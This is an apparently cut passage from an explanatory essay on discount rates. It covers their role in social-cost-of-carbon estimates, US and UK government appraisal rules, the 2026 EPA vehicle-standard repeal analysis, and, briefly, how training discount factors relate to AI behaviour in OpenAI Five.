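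An inspector who checked only the agent's discount factor would find no difference between the two. The value judgment now lies in the approvals, where it may be harder to see, because people who rate actions rarely write down a discount rate. An overseer with 30 seconds for each decision may ignore any harm that takes longer than that to identify, whatever they believe about future generations. The town could reduce this risk by requiring whoever approves the pumping to consult a fifty-year forecast of the water level first.

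## How far the discount rate decides what climate models recommend

Stern and Nordhaus reached very different conclusions about how fast to cut emissions, and critics traced most of the gap to their discount rates. An economist can test this by changing only the discount rate in a climate-economy model and running it again. If the recommended policy hardly changes, the argument about discounting has little practical importance.

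### From a tonne of carbon dioxide to a price

Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, describe the four steps that most integrated assessment models follow:

1. Forecasts of population and income produce a path of future emissions.
2. A climate model turns the emissions into concentrations of carbon dioxide, temperatures and sea levels.
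3. A damage function turns the warming into losses measured in money.
4. Discounting turns the losses of every future year into one present value.

To find the social cost of carbon, economists run the model a second time with a small amount of carbon dioxide added in one year. They discount the extra damage in each later year, add up the results, and divide the total by the number of tonnes added.

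The third step is simple in DICE, Nordhaus's model. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the 2023 version, in which damage rises with the square of the warming since pre-industrial times. Warming of 3 °C costs 3.1% of the world's output, and warming of 4.5 °C costs 7%. Of the 3.1%, 1.6 points come from published studies, 1 point from an estimate for tipping points, and half a point from the modellers' own judgment about effects that the studies leave out. Because damage rises with the square of warming, an extra tenth of a degree does about three times as much harm at 3 °C as at 1 °C. Damage also grows with the economy, because it is a share of output.

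About 40% of a pulse of carbon dioxide is still in the air after 100 years and about 20% after 1,000, according to Johansson, Azar and colleagues (2025) in *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus*.

A simple example shows why the last step matters so much. Suppose one tonne does $1 of damage next year, and the damage then grows by 1% a year forever. At a discount rate r above 1%, the present value is 1/(r − 0.01), which is $25 at 5%, $50 at 3%, $100 at 2% and $200 at 1.5%. The present value depends on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate of the damage, so cutting the discount rate by half a point matters far more at 2% than at 5%. The model's end date also matters more at low rates. Stopping after 280 years would remove about 6% of the present value at 2%, but a quarter of it at 1.5%.

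### The same tonne at different rates

The full models behave in much the same way. The table compares three sets of estimates of the social cost of carbon for a tonne emitted in 2020. They include those in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), which the agency prepared before the government stopped using the measure.

| Discount rate | EPA (2020 dollars) | Rennert and colleagues (2020 dollars) | Barrage and Nordhaus (2019 dollars) |
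|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | – | – | $32 |
| 4% | – | – | $49 |
| 3% | – | $80 | $87 |
| 2.5% | $120 | $118 | – |
| 2% | $190 | $185 | $176 |
| 1.5% | $340 | $308 | – |
| 1% | – | – | $485 |

The rates in the first two columns are starting rates that change over time, while those in the third stay constant. Barrage and Nordhaus were surprised at how closely different models agree when they use the same rate. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because EPA took one of its three damage estimates from Rennert and colleagues' model and used the same population and income forecasts. But DICE is a separate model, and it gives almost the same answer at 2%.

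Suppose a regulation would cut emissions at a cost of $150 a tonne. On EPA's figures, it passes a cost-benefit test at discount rates of 1.5% and 2% but fails at 2.5%. A regulation that costs $50 a tonne passes at all three rates, and one that costs $500 fails at all three. So the choice of discount rate decides the cases in between, and there are probably many of them.

It does not decide whether the world should do more than it does now. Barrage and Nordhaus put the world's current average carbon price at about $6 a tonne, well below even the $32 that they calculate at 5%. At their own preferred rate, the best policy holds warming in 2100 to 2.6 °C, compared with 3.6 °C under current policies. A limit of 2 °C passes their cost-benefit test if the rate is a constant 2%. Even at their preferred rate, the 2 °C limit produces a net gain of $107 trillion, about nine-tenths of the $120 trillion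 from the best policy. Someone who picks the stricter target and turns out to be wrong about discounting therefore loses fairly little compared with someone who does nothing. (These totals assume that every country takes part and charges the same carbon price, which is very optimistic.)

Nordhaus's preferred rate has also changed. It now starts at 4.5%, which combines a risk-free return of 2% with 2.5 points for risk. The 2% matches the EPA's central rate. The 2.5 points rest on an estimate that money spent on cutting emissions shares half the risk of ordinary investment, which carries a 5% premium. If cutting emissions works more like insurance, the adjustment should lower the rate instead. Barrage and Nordhaus admit that the evidence for their estimate is thin, but the question is at least an empirical one. Much of the remaining gap between their headline figure of $66 a tonne and the others'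 $185 or $190 therefore comes from a disagreement about financial risk and has little to do with how much future people matter.

### Whether the damage estimates matter as much

EPA's figures suggest that the estimated cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide depends more on the discount rate than on the choice of damage model. Lowering the rate from 2.5% to 1.5% multiplies the cost by 2.8, while replacing one of EPA's three damage models with another changes it by about a fifth at most. At 2%, the three models give $190, $190 and $200.

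Three damage models can agree closely and all be too low if they leave out the same kinds of damage. EPA lists large categories that its estimates mostly leave out, such as changes in rainfall, extreme weather and tipping points. So close agreement between the models doesn't mean that anyone knows the damage to within a fifth.

Rennert and colleagues measured the two effects by updating DICE's 2016 version one piece at a time:

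| Change | Social cost of carbon afterwards | Share of the total rise | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $44 | – | – |
| New climate model, forecasts and discounting method, at 3% | $59 | 11% | 1.34 |
| New damage functions | $80 | 15% | 1.36 |
| Rate lowered from 3% to 2% | $185 | 74% | 2.31 |

The 74% figure somewhat overstates the rate's importance because the lower rate was applied last, to an estimate that the other changes had already raised. In proportional terms, which do not depend on the order of the changes, the lower rate still accounts for about 58% of the rise and the new damage functions for about 21%.

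The comparison also depends on which damage functions one considers. Johansson and colleagues used Nordhaus's older damage function and a much more pessimistic one, and switching between them changed the social cost of carbon a little over threefold. Lowering the discount rate from about 4.3% to about 2% multiplied it by 11 to 16. In DICE itself, Barrage and Nordhaus tripled the damage from any given warming and got a social cost of carbon of $124 a tonne, about what a constant discount rate between 2% and 3% would produce with the ordinary damage function.

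Whether a model assumes that warming slows economic growth can matter more than a percentage point on the discount rate. Most models assume that a hot year lowers output only in that year. Others assume that warming slows growth, so each year's loss carries over into all later years. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (Tol, 2025) compared estimates published from 1980 to 2023. Studies that included growth effects gave estimates averaging about $72 higher per tonne of carbon dioxide (converted from carbon, in 2010 dollars). An extra percentage point of pure time preference lowered the estimate by about $31, and an extra 1% of income lost at 2.5 °C of warming raised it by only about $5. These are averages across very different studies, and the regressions explain no more than about a sixth of the variation. Still, whether warming harms growth is a factual question, and settling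 it could change the social cost of carbon as much as a fairly large change in the ethical choice of time preference.

The discount rate matters less for pollutants that disappear quickly. EPA's cost for a tonne of methane, which leaves the air much sooner than carbon dioxide, rises only 1.8-fold when the discount rate falls from 2.5% to 1.5%. Contrails, the icy clouds that aircraft leave behind, last for hours. Johansson and colleagues found that the cost of the warming they cause depends more on the damage function than on the discount rate.

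The discount rate still affects whether an airline should reroute planes to avoid making contrails, because detours burn more fuel. At a discount rate of about 2%, the world's contrails do 8% to 10% as much harm as the carbon dioxide from the same flights. At 4.3%, the figure is 46% to 57%, which makes detours look much more attractive. Climate scientists often compare pollutants without a discount rate, by adding up each one's heating effect over a fixed period. Choosing the period has a similar effect to choosing a discount rate, because any heating after the period ends is ignored, even if the result looks like pure physics. By this measure, the heating effect of contrails is 57% of that of the carbon dioxide over 50 years, 33% over 100 years and 9% over 500.

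### Why uncertainty lowers the rate for the distant future

All these calculations treat each discount rate as certain. Weitzman argued in 1998 that uncertainty about the rate is itself a reason to use a lower one for the distant future.

Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The obvious compromise is 4%. But the present value of a project depends on the discount factor, the weight left after t years, so Weitzman averaged the factors and then worked out which single rate would give the same weight:

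r(t) = −(1/t) ln(½e^(−0.01t) + ½e^(−0.07t))

| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.0009 | 0.184 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 0.050 | practically none | 0.025 | 1.2% |

By this calculation, $1 million of damage in a century is worth about $184,000 today, ten times its value at 4%. If 7% is right, the damage is worth only about $900, so nearly all of the expected value comes from the possibility that 1% is right. The implied rate therefore falls towards 1% as the horizon lengthens. An unknown death rate leads to hyperbolic discounting for the same reason.

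The argument holds only if the uncertainty lasts. If a coin toss set the rate at 1% or 7% each year, high and low years would mostly cancel out, and the implied rate would stay close to 4% at every horizon. Real interest rates behave in a way that falls between this case and a single toss that fixes the rate permanently. EPA estimated the decline from historical interest rates, and its 2% is only the average for the first decade.

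Christian Gollier obtained the opposite result in 2004 by calculating what a dollar invested today would grow to. After 100 years it becomes $2.72 at 1% or $1,097 at 7%. The average is about $550, which a steady rate of 6.3% would also produce. This implied rate *rises* towards 7% over longer periods. For the project that costs $1 and prevents $10 of harm in a century, Weitzman's method values the benefit at $1.84, so the project should go ahead. Under Gollier's method it should not, because the $10 benefit is far less than the $550 average from investing the dollar.

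Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in 2010. Both calculations had treated a dollar as equally useful whichever rate turned out to be right. But if capital earns 7% for a century, people at the end of it will be so rich that another dollar does them little good. Once an analyst allows for this, the two methods give the same rate, and if the uncertainty lasts, that rate declines towards the lowest possible value. In the simplest model with η = 1, Weitzman's original figures are exactly right.

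None of this shows what an agency should do when experts disagree about ethics. Suppose that 1% and 7% are two people's opinions about what we owe to later generations. If the agency averages their discount factors, the person who favours 1% supplies 99.8% of the combined weight at 100 years. That may be a good outcome, but it is not an even compromise. Drupp and colleagues note that the right way to combine experts' answers depends on whether the experts disagree about values or are making uncertain forecasts, and that there is no generally accepted method.

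### What the economists said

In an earlier survey, Weitzman asked over 2,000 economists which discount rate they would use for climate change. Their answers ranged from −3% to 27%, but he did not ask for their reasons. Drupp and colleagues designed their survey to find out some of those reasons. In 2014 they wrote to 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals. They used replies from 197, of whom 185 gave figures. Later responses and refusals that came with explanations brought the total to 262.

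Respondents had to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects that would affect later generations. They gave their own figures for growth, pure time preference (δ), η and the risk-free interest rate over more than 100 years. They also said how much weight to give ethics relative to market returns, which discount rate they would recommend, and the highest and lowest rates they would be comfortable with.

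The recommended rates ranged from 0% to 10%, with a mean of 2.27% and a median of 2%. About 77% of the economists found 2% acceptable, more than for any other rate. Some 58% accepted Stern's 1.4%, and 31% accepted 4.5%, the rate Nordhaus had used for the long term. The economists therefore agreed much more than the public dispute suggested.

Respondents agreed less on the inputs to the rate. The most common value of δ was zero, but the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1% and one respondent chose 8%. How much respondents relied on ethics also explained part of the spread in their recommended rates. Statistically, an economist who relied only on market returns would recommend a rate about two points higher than one who relied only on ethics. Only 36 respondents recommended the rate that the Ramsey rule would give with their own figures. On average, respondents recommended a rate 1.2 points lower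 than the rule would give, often because they were worried about uncertain growth or about nature becoming scarcer and therefore more valuable.

The sample was also narrow. Only 16 of the people who gave figures were women. Economists based in Europe recommended 1.9% on average and those elsewhere 2.6%, and Drupp and colleagues concede that relying on leading journals may have under-represented developing countries. Research on the social cost of carbon has a similar gap. Tol found no papers on it from Latin America or Africa, where many of the people most exposed to climate damage live.

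### What the philosophers said

Four researchers who had worked on the first survey then put the same questions to philosophers, and reported the results in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023). They identified 46 philosophers with relevant expertise, and 29 took part in 2016 and 2017. Only 11 recommended a rate. Their mean was 2.27%, the same as the economists', and their median was 2.4%. Ten of the 11 found 2% acceptable.

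Most of the philosophers who took part declined to name any rate, so the responses don't show that the profession supports 2%. Several objected to the whole method because a single sum of discounted welfare leaves out rights, duties and the distribution of income. The philosophers who did name a rate were probably those who found the question least objectionable.

Nesje and colleagues put both groups' values into an updated version of DICE:

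| Values used | δ | η | Social cost of carbon in 2020 | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median philosopher | 0.075% | 1.25 | $219 | about 1.4 °C |
| Median economist | 0.5% | 1 | $227 | about 1.4 °C |

The costs are in 2020 dollars. The two climate paths are nearly identical, and both meet the goals of the Paris Agreement.

However, no philosopher in the survey held the combination in the first row, which pairs the median δ with the median η. When the researchers ran the model separately for each person and took the median result, the cost fell to $112 for philosophers and $130 for economists, and warming by 2100 rose to about 1.8 °C. Summarising the same answers differently therefore lowered the cost of a tonne by nearly half, and the difference between the two professions was much smaller than that.

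### Different reasons for the same 2%

The agreement comes from two differences that happen to cancel out. The median philosopher gives later welfare more weight than the median economist does, which lowers the rate, but also cares more about inequality, which raises the rate if later people are richer. With growth of 1.6% a year, the economists' median forecast, the Ramsey rule gives both a discount rate of about 2.1%.

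The two experts would still disagree about how bad a loss is when it falls on a poorer person. Suppose a flood destroys $1,000 belonging to someone with a fifth of the average income. At η = 1, this is as bad as an average person losing $5,000, and at η = 1.25, it is as bad as an average person losing about $7,500. An analyst who knows only that both experts chose 2% could not tell that they disagree.

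The respondents differed further in their written comments. Some who chose a positive δ wanted to allow for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to benefit. An economist thought analysts should defer to people's own preferences. One philosopher drew on the Confucian idea of differentiated love, which would favour the next few generations and then decline to zero. Another would set η at 0 for wrongful harm to future generations, such as climate change, and at 1.5 for all other effects. On that last view, later people's wealth is a reason to discount the benefits we give them but not the injuries we do them, so a single official rate can't be right for both.

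EPA also arrived at 2%, mainly from the returns on government bonds, although it acknowledged that the choice has "normative dimensions". It then fitted δ and η to reproduce that rate, using the same method as Rennert and colleagues, and got a δ of 0.2% and an η of 1.24, close to the median philosopher's values. This δ depends on the starting rate, though a reader could easily take it for a moral judgment that future people count almost equally. When Rennert and colleagues fit the same rule to a starting rate of 3%, δ comes out at 0.8%. So a rise in bond yields could quadruple δ even if nobody's views about future generations changed.

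The reasons for choosing a 2% discount rate would matter most if growth stopped. The median philosopher's rate would fall to about 0.1% and the median economist's to 0.5%, while someone who based the 2% on bond yields would keep it until yields fell. Damage of $1 million a century from now would then have a present value of about $928,000 at the philosopher's rate, $607,000 at the economist's and $138,000 at 2%.

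## How governments choose discount rates and time limits for regulation

A government that reviews hundreds of rules and projects a year can't debate how much to value future people each time. Most governments therefore set a discount rate in general instructions that all their analysts must follow. Unlike the γ of 0.99 in a software library, this rate has a known author, a date and usually a published reason, so critics know whom to challenge. Agencies also make other choices about time, some of which can matter more than the rate.

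### The 3% and the 7%

In the United States, the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets most government discount rates in documents called circulars. Circular A-94 covers federal spending programmes. In the 1992 version, OMB chose a rate of 7% after inflation, its estimate of the average pre-tax return on private capital. Circular A-4, issued in 2003, covers regulation. In it, OMB asks agencies to calculate a rule's net benefits twice, once at 7% and once at 3%.

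The right rate depends on where the money for a rule comes from. The 7% rate is for costs that reduce investment. For example, a company that has to buy a filter may put off buying a machine. The 3% rate is for costs that reduce consumption, such as through higher shop prices. OMB based the 3% on what savers earned, after inflation, from lending to the government. Ten-year Treasury notes had paid an average of 8.1% a year since 1973, while prices had risen by 5% a year. Neither rate is an estimate of how much later people matter, although OMB allowed agencies to add a lower rate for rules with important effects on future generations.

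The 7% rate accounts crudely for lost investment, because it takes more off a benefit for every year of delay, however much investment the rule displaces. In 2023 OMB replaced both rates with a default of 2%, again based on Treasury yields, and dealt with lost investment separately. Analysts would multiply any investment a rule displaced by the *shadow price of capital*, which is how much consumption a dollar of investment is worth.

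Suppose a rule costs $1 today and prevents $5 of damage in 30 years, and the whole dollar would otherwise have been invested. At 7%, the benefit is worth 66 cents today, so the rule fails. If a dollar of investment is worth $1.20 of consumption, then under the 2023 method the cost rises to $1.20 and the benefit is worth $2.76, so the rule passes easily.

OMB proposed a rate of 1.7% in its 2023 draft and settled on 2% after public comments and outside reviews. President Trump reversed the 2023 change by executive order on 31 January 2025, eleven days after taking office, and restored the 2003 text. He did not have to show that bond yields or returns on capital had changed. The restored 3% rate is based on yields between 1973 and 2003.

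### The rate for dams and levees

Federal water projects follow a different rule, which Congress enacted in 1974. Each year's rate is the average yield on Treasury securities with at least 15 years left to run, but it can't change by more than a quarter of a percentage point from the year before. If yields jumped from 3% to 5% and stayed there, the rate would take eight years to catch up.

The formula gave a rate of around 3% in the mid-2020s. At that rate, a dam that produces $10 million of benefits a year for 50 years is worth about $257 million. At the 7% rate in Circular A-94, it is worth $138 million. If the dam costs $200 million, its benefits exceed its cost at the government's 3% rate but not at its 7% rate.

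No official can adjust this rate to suit a favourite project, and anyone can check it against published yields. However, the formula is not especially good economics, because it uses yields that include compensation for inflation, while analysts usually measure a project's benefits in constant prices. Legislators could also still favour particular projects, and Congress protected some older ones from rising rates. A project that Congress had already authorised could keep its old rate of 3.25% until it was finished if local sponsors had promised by the end of 1969 to pay their share.

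### Leaving climate damage out of the total

A discount rate has no effect on a harm that analysts never convert into money. In May 2025, OMB told agencies to stop putting a monetary value on harm from greenhouse gases in nearly all cases. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025), the acting head of OMB's regulatory office, expected the cases that still needed such an estimate to be "few to none". For those cases, OMB told agencies to take their discount rates from the 2003 circular and normally count only damage within the United States.

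Clark's reason is that comparing very uncertain dollar figures with more concrete costs misleads the public. The memo lists eight uncertainties, ending with the choice of discount rates. These uncertainties are real, but an agency that leaves climate damage out when it adds up a rule's costs and benefits is counting that damage as zero, which is lower than any discount rate in Circular A-4 would make it.

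In 2008 a US federal appeals court faulted the transport department for giving no value to the carbon emissions that its fuel-economy standards would avoid. Clark replies that the Supreme Court has never required agencies to put a price on emissions, and that if a lower court does, the agency should ask the Justice Department whether the government can decline to follow the ruling in other cases. The memo also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a person who objects to it would normally have to challenge a particular regulation or permit.

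### The repeal of vehicle emission standards

In 2009 EPA found that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health and welfare, which obliged it to limit them. On 12 February 2026 it withdrew the finding and the limits. Without the limits, vehicles will be cheaper to make but will burn more fuel. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) estimates the repeal's effects from 2027 to 2055 in four scenarios. A positive figure means the repeal saves money overall.

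| Fuel prices | Fuel costs counted | Net saving at 3% | Net saving at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | Whole life of the vehicle | −$180 billion | $89 billion |
| Low oil price | Whole life of the vehicle | $250 billion | $320 billion |
| Official forecast | First 2.5 years | $790 billion | $600 billion |
| Low oil price | First 2.5 years | $920 billion | $680 billion |

In the first row, the discount rate alone determines whether the repeal is a loss or a gain. Buyers save money when they buy the vehicle and pay for the extra fuel in the years that follow, so a higher rate reduces the costs more than the savings. Raising the rate from 3% to 7% cuts the savings by about a third, from $1,290 billion to $850 billion, and the costs by nearly half, from $1,470 billion to $760 billion.

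The time limit on fuel costs matters even more. At a 3% discount rate, counting only the first 2.5 years of those costs improves the result by $970 billion, compared with $430 billion for assuming cheap oil and $269 billion for raising the rate to 7%.

The same thing happens with a single vehicle. Suppose a more efficient car saves its owners $500 a year in fuel for 15 years. Those savings are worth about $5,970 today at a 3% discount rate and $4,550 at 7%. If the analyst uses 3% but stops counting after 2.5 years, they are worth about $1,190. Technology that adds $3,000 to the car's price is therefore worth buying at either rate when all 15 years are counted, but not with the cutoff. Without the cutoff, an analyst would need a discount rate of about 42% to reduce the value to $1,190. OMB would be very unlikely to accept a rate that high, but its circular did not prevent EPA from presenting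 results with the cutoff.

### The argument over the 2.5 years

EPA based the cutoff on how people buy cars, not on a belief that later fuel costs are unimportant. Manufacturers have consistently told the agency that buyers will pay extra for about two or three years' worth of fuel savings, and surveys of buyers have had similar results. EPA therefore assumes in its model of the car market that buyers consider only the first 2.5 years. It made the same assumption in its 2024 analysis of the standards, but still counted the fuel savings over the vehicle's whole life as a benefit.

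Buyers may behave this way because they are inattentive or find the savings hard to work out. If so, the later savings are a real benefit that they overlook, and an analyst should count all of them. Alternatively, efficient cars may have drawbacks that the model leaves out, such as less power than the manufacturer could otherwise have offered. Buyers may then be right to pay so little, because the drawbacks cancel out much of the saving. EPA presents the full count and the 2.5-year count as the extremes and accepts that both explanations are probably partly true.

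The six studies EPA reviewed also disagree, with preferred estimates of the share of future fuel costs that buyers take into account ranging from 16% to 101%. The agency concedes that 2.5 years is at the low end. One commenter on the proposal pointed out that one study's preferred results implied about seven years. Others objected to using the limit for heavy trucks, since haulage firms watch their fuel bills closely. Elsewhere in the analysis, EPA assumes that truck operators will buy technology that pays for itself within ten years, but it kept the 2.5-year limit when it added up the costs.

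*EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis* (Tsai, 2026), a commentary for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argues that EPA has misread this research. If a car saves $100 a year on fuel for eight years, the savings are worth about $600 at a 7% discount rate. A buyer who would pay only $130 extra for the car still saves fuel in all eight years. Tsai points out that one study found that buyers consider only about 22% of fuel costs, and also that stricter standards had raised public welfare by $83 billion. On this view, buyers' short-sightedness is a reason to have standards, since the market won't supply the savings without them.

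This is a strong reply if buyers are mostly inattentive, but it doesn't rule out hidden drawbacks. Another study in EPA's review found that buyers value better performance about three times as much as a comparable improvement in fuel economy. The study calculated that making cars slightly more efficient would leave buyers slightly worse off.

At a 3% discount rate, EPA's full count gives a loss of $180 billion from the repeal, and the cutoff removes $970 billion of costs. The repeal would therefore break even if hidden drawbacks offset about 19% of those costs. That share isn't implausible, so the case against the cutoff doesn't prove that the repeal loses money for drivers. But EPA would have been clearer if it had estimated the drawbacks and listed them as a cost of the standards. Readers could then have disputed the estimate directly, whereas a 2.5-year limit looks like an assumption about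 time rather than about drawbacks.

All of this leaves out climate damage. The official notice of the repeal in the Federal Register (2026) estimates that it will add 8.3 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2055. Even at $32 a tonne, the lowest of the estimates compared in the previous section, that is roughly $270 billion of damage, and drawbacks would then have to cancel out about 46% of the removed costs. At EPA's own 2023 figure of $190 a tonne, the damage comes to about $1.6 trillion, and the repeal would be a loss in every scenario at 3%. (These are rough figures that cover damage worldwide, and under Clark's guidance an agency would normally count only the part that falls on the United States.)

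EPA also put no money value on the health effects of fine particles and ozone, because it thinks its earlier estimates gave a false impression of precision. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) notes that these pollutants accounted for a large part of the benefits EPA had claimed for its vehicle standards. In 2024 EPA estimated the net benefits of its newest standards at about $2 trillion for cars and lighter trucks and $280 billion for heavy ones. Two years later, three of its four scenarios showed net benefits from abolishing the standards.

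### What objectors could do about the repeal

An executive order requires agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major rules. EPA published a draft analysis and invited comments. The draft included a scenario in which petrol was simply $1 a gallon cheaper than the official forecast. After critics called this arbitrary, EPA replaced it with a published low-price forecast, in which oil costs $47 a barrel instead of $91. EPA kept the 2.5-year limit, saying that the two ways of counting fuel costs gave reasonable bounds.

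Because EPA published all four scenarios at both rates, Tsai could use the agency's own table to show that the repeal loses $180 billion under the more usual assumptions. But few people read such tables, and EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the economics of the repeal advertises savings of over $1.3 trillion without mentioning that drivers will pay more for fuel. That figure is close to the total savings, before subtracting costs, in the scenarios at a 3% discount rate. At the same rate, with the official fuel forecast and all fuel costs counted, the costs are $1.47 trillion, which is more than the savings.

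The agency used a third time horizon for the government's separate account of how much its deregulation saves. In the Federal Register notice, it put the savings from the repeal at $769 billion for this account, using a 7% discount rate and no end date. OMB's instructions for the account require agencies to cover the full duration of a rule's effects. The agency therefore assessed the same repeal over 2.5 years for fuel costs in two scenarios, 29 years in the main analysis and an unlimited period in the deregulation account. Each horizon has its own official reason, but a reader who sees only one of the results cannot tell how much it depends on the time limit.

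Courts may never consider whether the 2.5-year limit is reasonable. Chemnick reported in *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts* (2026) that states, health and environmental groups, and industry groups had filed challenges by the time the repeal took effect in April 2026. EPA says it did not rely on any part of the cost-benefit analysis to justify the repeal, because in its view the Clean Air Act never gave it the power to regulate vehicle emissions to protect the global climate. If the judges decide the case on that question, they won't need to examine the fuel costs.

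Congress has more freedom. The Congressional Research Service suggests that it could ask EPA for a new analysis that puts a value on health and climate effects and counts fuel costs over a longer period. This would give the public better information without changing the rule. Congress could also pass a law stating whether greenhouse gases are pollutants under the Act, which could settle the matter without agreement on how to discount the future.

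### How the British Treasury built 3.5%

Britain's Treasury sets the discount rate for almost all public projects and regulations in a guide called the Green Book. Until 2003 it based the rate on the returns that money could earn in the private sector. It then switched to a version of the Ramsey rule, which HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025) sets out. With η for the Treasury's μ, the formula is

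r = δ + L + ηg = 0.5% + 1% + 1 × 2% = 3.5%

The extra term L allows for catastrophes and other large risks that analysts normally leave out of their forecasts. The 2% for growth was the average annual rise in consumption per person from 1949 to 1999. The rate falls to 3% for effects in years 31 to 75 and to 2.5% after that, for the reasons Weitzman gave. Health benefits have a separate rate of 1.5%, because the Treasury did not think that an extra year of healthy life matters less when people are richer. Since 2018, analysts have also counted nothing beyond 125 years.

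During a wider review of the Green Book in 2025, several organisations complained that the rate was unfair to large schemes with benefits far in the future. In response, the Treasury commissioned an independent review from two economists, Mark Freeman and Ben Groom. Both had worked on the survey of economists that found broad support for 2% and had reviewed the British rate for the Treasury in 2018. The Treasury gave them full control over their report's content but kept the right to reject its recommendations.

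### What the 2026 review recommends

Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommend a starting rate of 3% for standard projects. They lower expected growth to 1.5%, which is closer to recent experience, and raise η to 1.25. They also subtract half a point for the risk of rare economic disasters, because a society that might suddenly become much poorer has more reason to put something aside. With δ still at 0.5%, the sum is

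0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

They don't treat this as exact. They use 2% because inflation-linked government bonds were paying slightly over 2% in June 2026, and the experts they surveyed and much international guidance also pointed to about 2%. They keep δ at 0.5% based on expert opinion and the best available evidence, although they admit that good evidence is scarce.

They then add 1% for risk, because most public projects, like shares, pay off least in recessions. Their estimates of this premium were about 0.5% from welfare theory and 1.9% from financial markets. The 1% is the same size as the old L but covers only the tendency of projects to do well in good times, whereas L covered extinction, death and obsolescence in unspecified proportions.

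For projects that help most in a disaster, such as preparing for a pandemic, the starting rate is 1.5% and the risk adjustment is −0.5%.

| Years ahead | Green Book when the review began | Standard projects | Projects that pay off in disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 3.5% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 31 to 75 | 3% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 76 to 125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Beyond 125 | Not counted | Separate welfare analysis | Separate welfare analysis |

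Suppose a sea barrier costs £100 million now and prevents £5 million of flood damage a year from year 31 to year 125. These benefits are worth about £57 million on the existing schedule and £76 million on the new standard one, both less than the barrier's cost. If the barrier qualifies as protection against disasters, the benefits are worth about £200 million, about twice its cost.

How officials classify the barrier therefore matters much more than the cut from 3.5% to 3%. Ordinary flooding would probably not qualify, since it does not coincide with national decline, but a department might argue that a flood in the capital would cause a deep recession. Freeman and Groom would allow the lower rate only with the Treasury's explicit consent. Much of the discretion would then lie in granting exceptions, so it would help if the Treasury published its reasons for each one.

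The review would also end the special rate for health. Analysts would express health benefits in money, assume people value health more as they grow richer, and then discount at the ordinary rate. If the value of health rises by 2% a year, discounting it at 3.5% gives almost the same result as the current health rate of 1.5%. Freeman and Groom want the rate to allow only for delay and risk. They would put environmental scarcity, regional inequality and similar concerns in the estimates of costs and benefits, where other people can see and dispute them.

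### One rate or a range

At the time of the review, the Green Book included a test in which analysts of very long-term projects repeated their calculations with δ set to zero. Freeman and Groom would abolish this test, along with all other sensitivity analysis on the discount rate. They argue that a present value should reflect the Treasury's single best view of what improves social welfare, and that fairness between generations needs a separate discussion. Analysts would support that discussion by reporting an intergenerational project's undiscounted costs and benefits for each year.

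There is a good case for a single discount rate, because a department that can choose among several can quote whichever favours its project. The editors of Parfit's essay also noticed this danger. Undiscounted figures give ministers information that a present value hides. For the sea barrier, they would see that spending £100 million now prevents £475 million of damage, nearly all of it to people not yet born. But they would still have to judge how much weight to give that damage, and a busy minister may simply look at the present value of £76 million and refuse.

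With δ at zero and everything else as the review recommends, the barrier's benefits are worth about £103 million, so it just passes. A minister who saw only the £76 million figure would not learn that refusing the barrier depends on half a percentage point of pure time preference. Freeman and Groom give a plausible range for δ of 0% to 0.5%. If all four parameters in their calculation were at the low end of their ranges, the risk-free rate would be 0%, and if all were at the high end, it would be about 3.1%. Both extremes are unlikely, but £1 million in 100 years would be worth £1 million today at the lower rate and about £46,000 at the higher rate. Freeman and Groom acknowledge that long-term appraisals are "hypersensitive" to the rate, which seems a good reason to show ministers how sensitive a particular decision is.

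The US OMB's requirement to use two discount rates was useful because it showed readers of the vehicle analysis that the baseline had a loss at 3% and a gain at 7%. Anyone relying on the analysis therefore had to say which rate was right. If OMB had required only 7%, readers would not have seen the loss.

A government could get most of the benefits of both systems by using one official rate for decisions and requiring every long-term appraisal to also report results at the same second rate, so that departments could not pick one to suit their projects. Analysts could also report the rate at which a project breaks even, to show ministers how close the decision was. The Treasury would still have to choose the official rate. It had published a formal response to the review by the end of November 2026. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) lists that response alongside the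 report and its technical annexes, so readers can compare what the experts recommended with what the government accepted.

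## Whether a training discount factor shapes a deployed AI system's choices

The British Treasury sets a discount rate, and its analysts use that number directly in the calculation for deciding on a project. An engineer uses a discount factor, γ, to train an AI system, but the finished system may or may not behave as if it discounts at that rate. If it doesn't, the public learns little from knowing γ. How much γ matters depends a good deal on the kind of system.

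### Game players and controllers

OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, is a good historical case because its engineers kept changing γ. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters fight over a map for about 45 minutes, and the program picks an action every 0.133 seconds, or roughly 20,000 times a game. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) express the effective horizon in game time by multiplying the number of steps by the length of a step. They raised it from 60 seconds to 840 over ten months of training. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives γ as 1 − 1/6300, which corresponds to a horizon of 6,300 steps, or the same 840 seconds.

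| Horizon in game time | γ | Weight of a reward 20 minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds | 0.99, the usual default | practically none |
| 60 seconds | 0.9978 | practically none |
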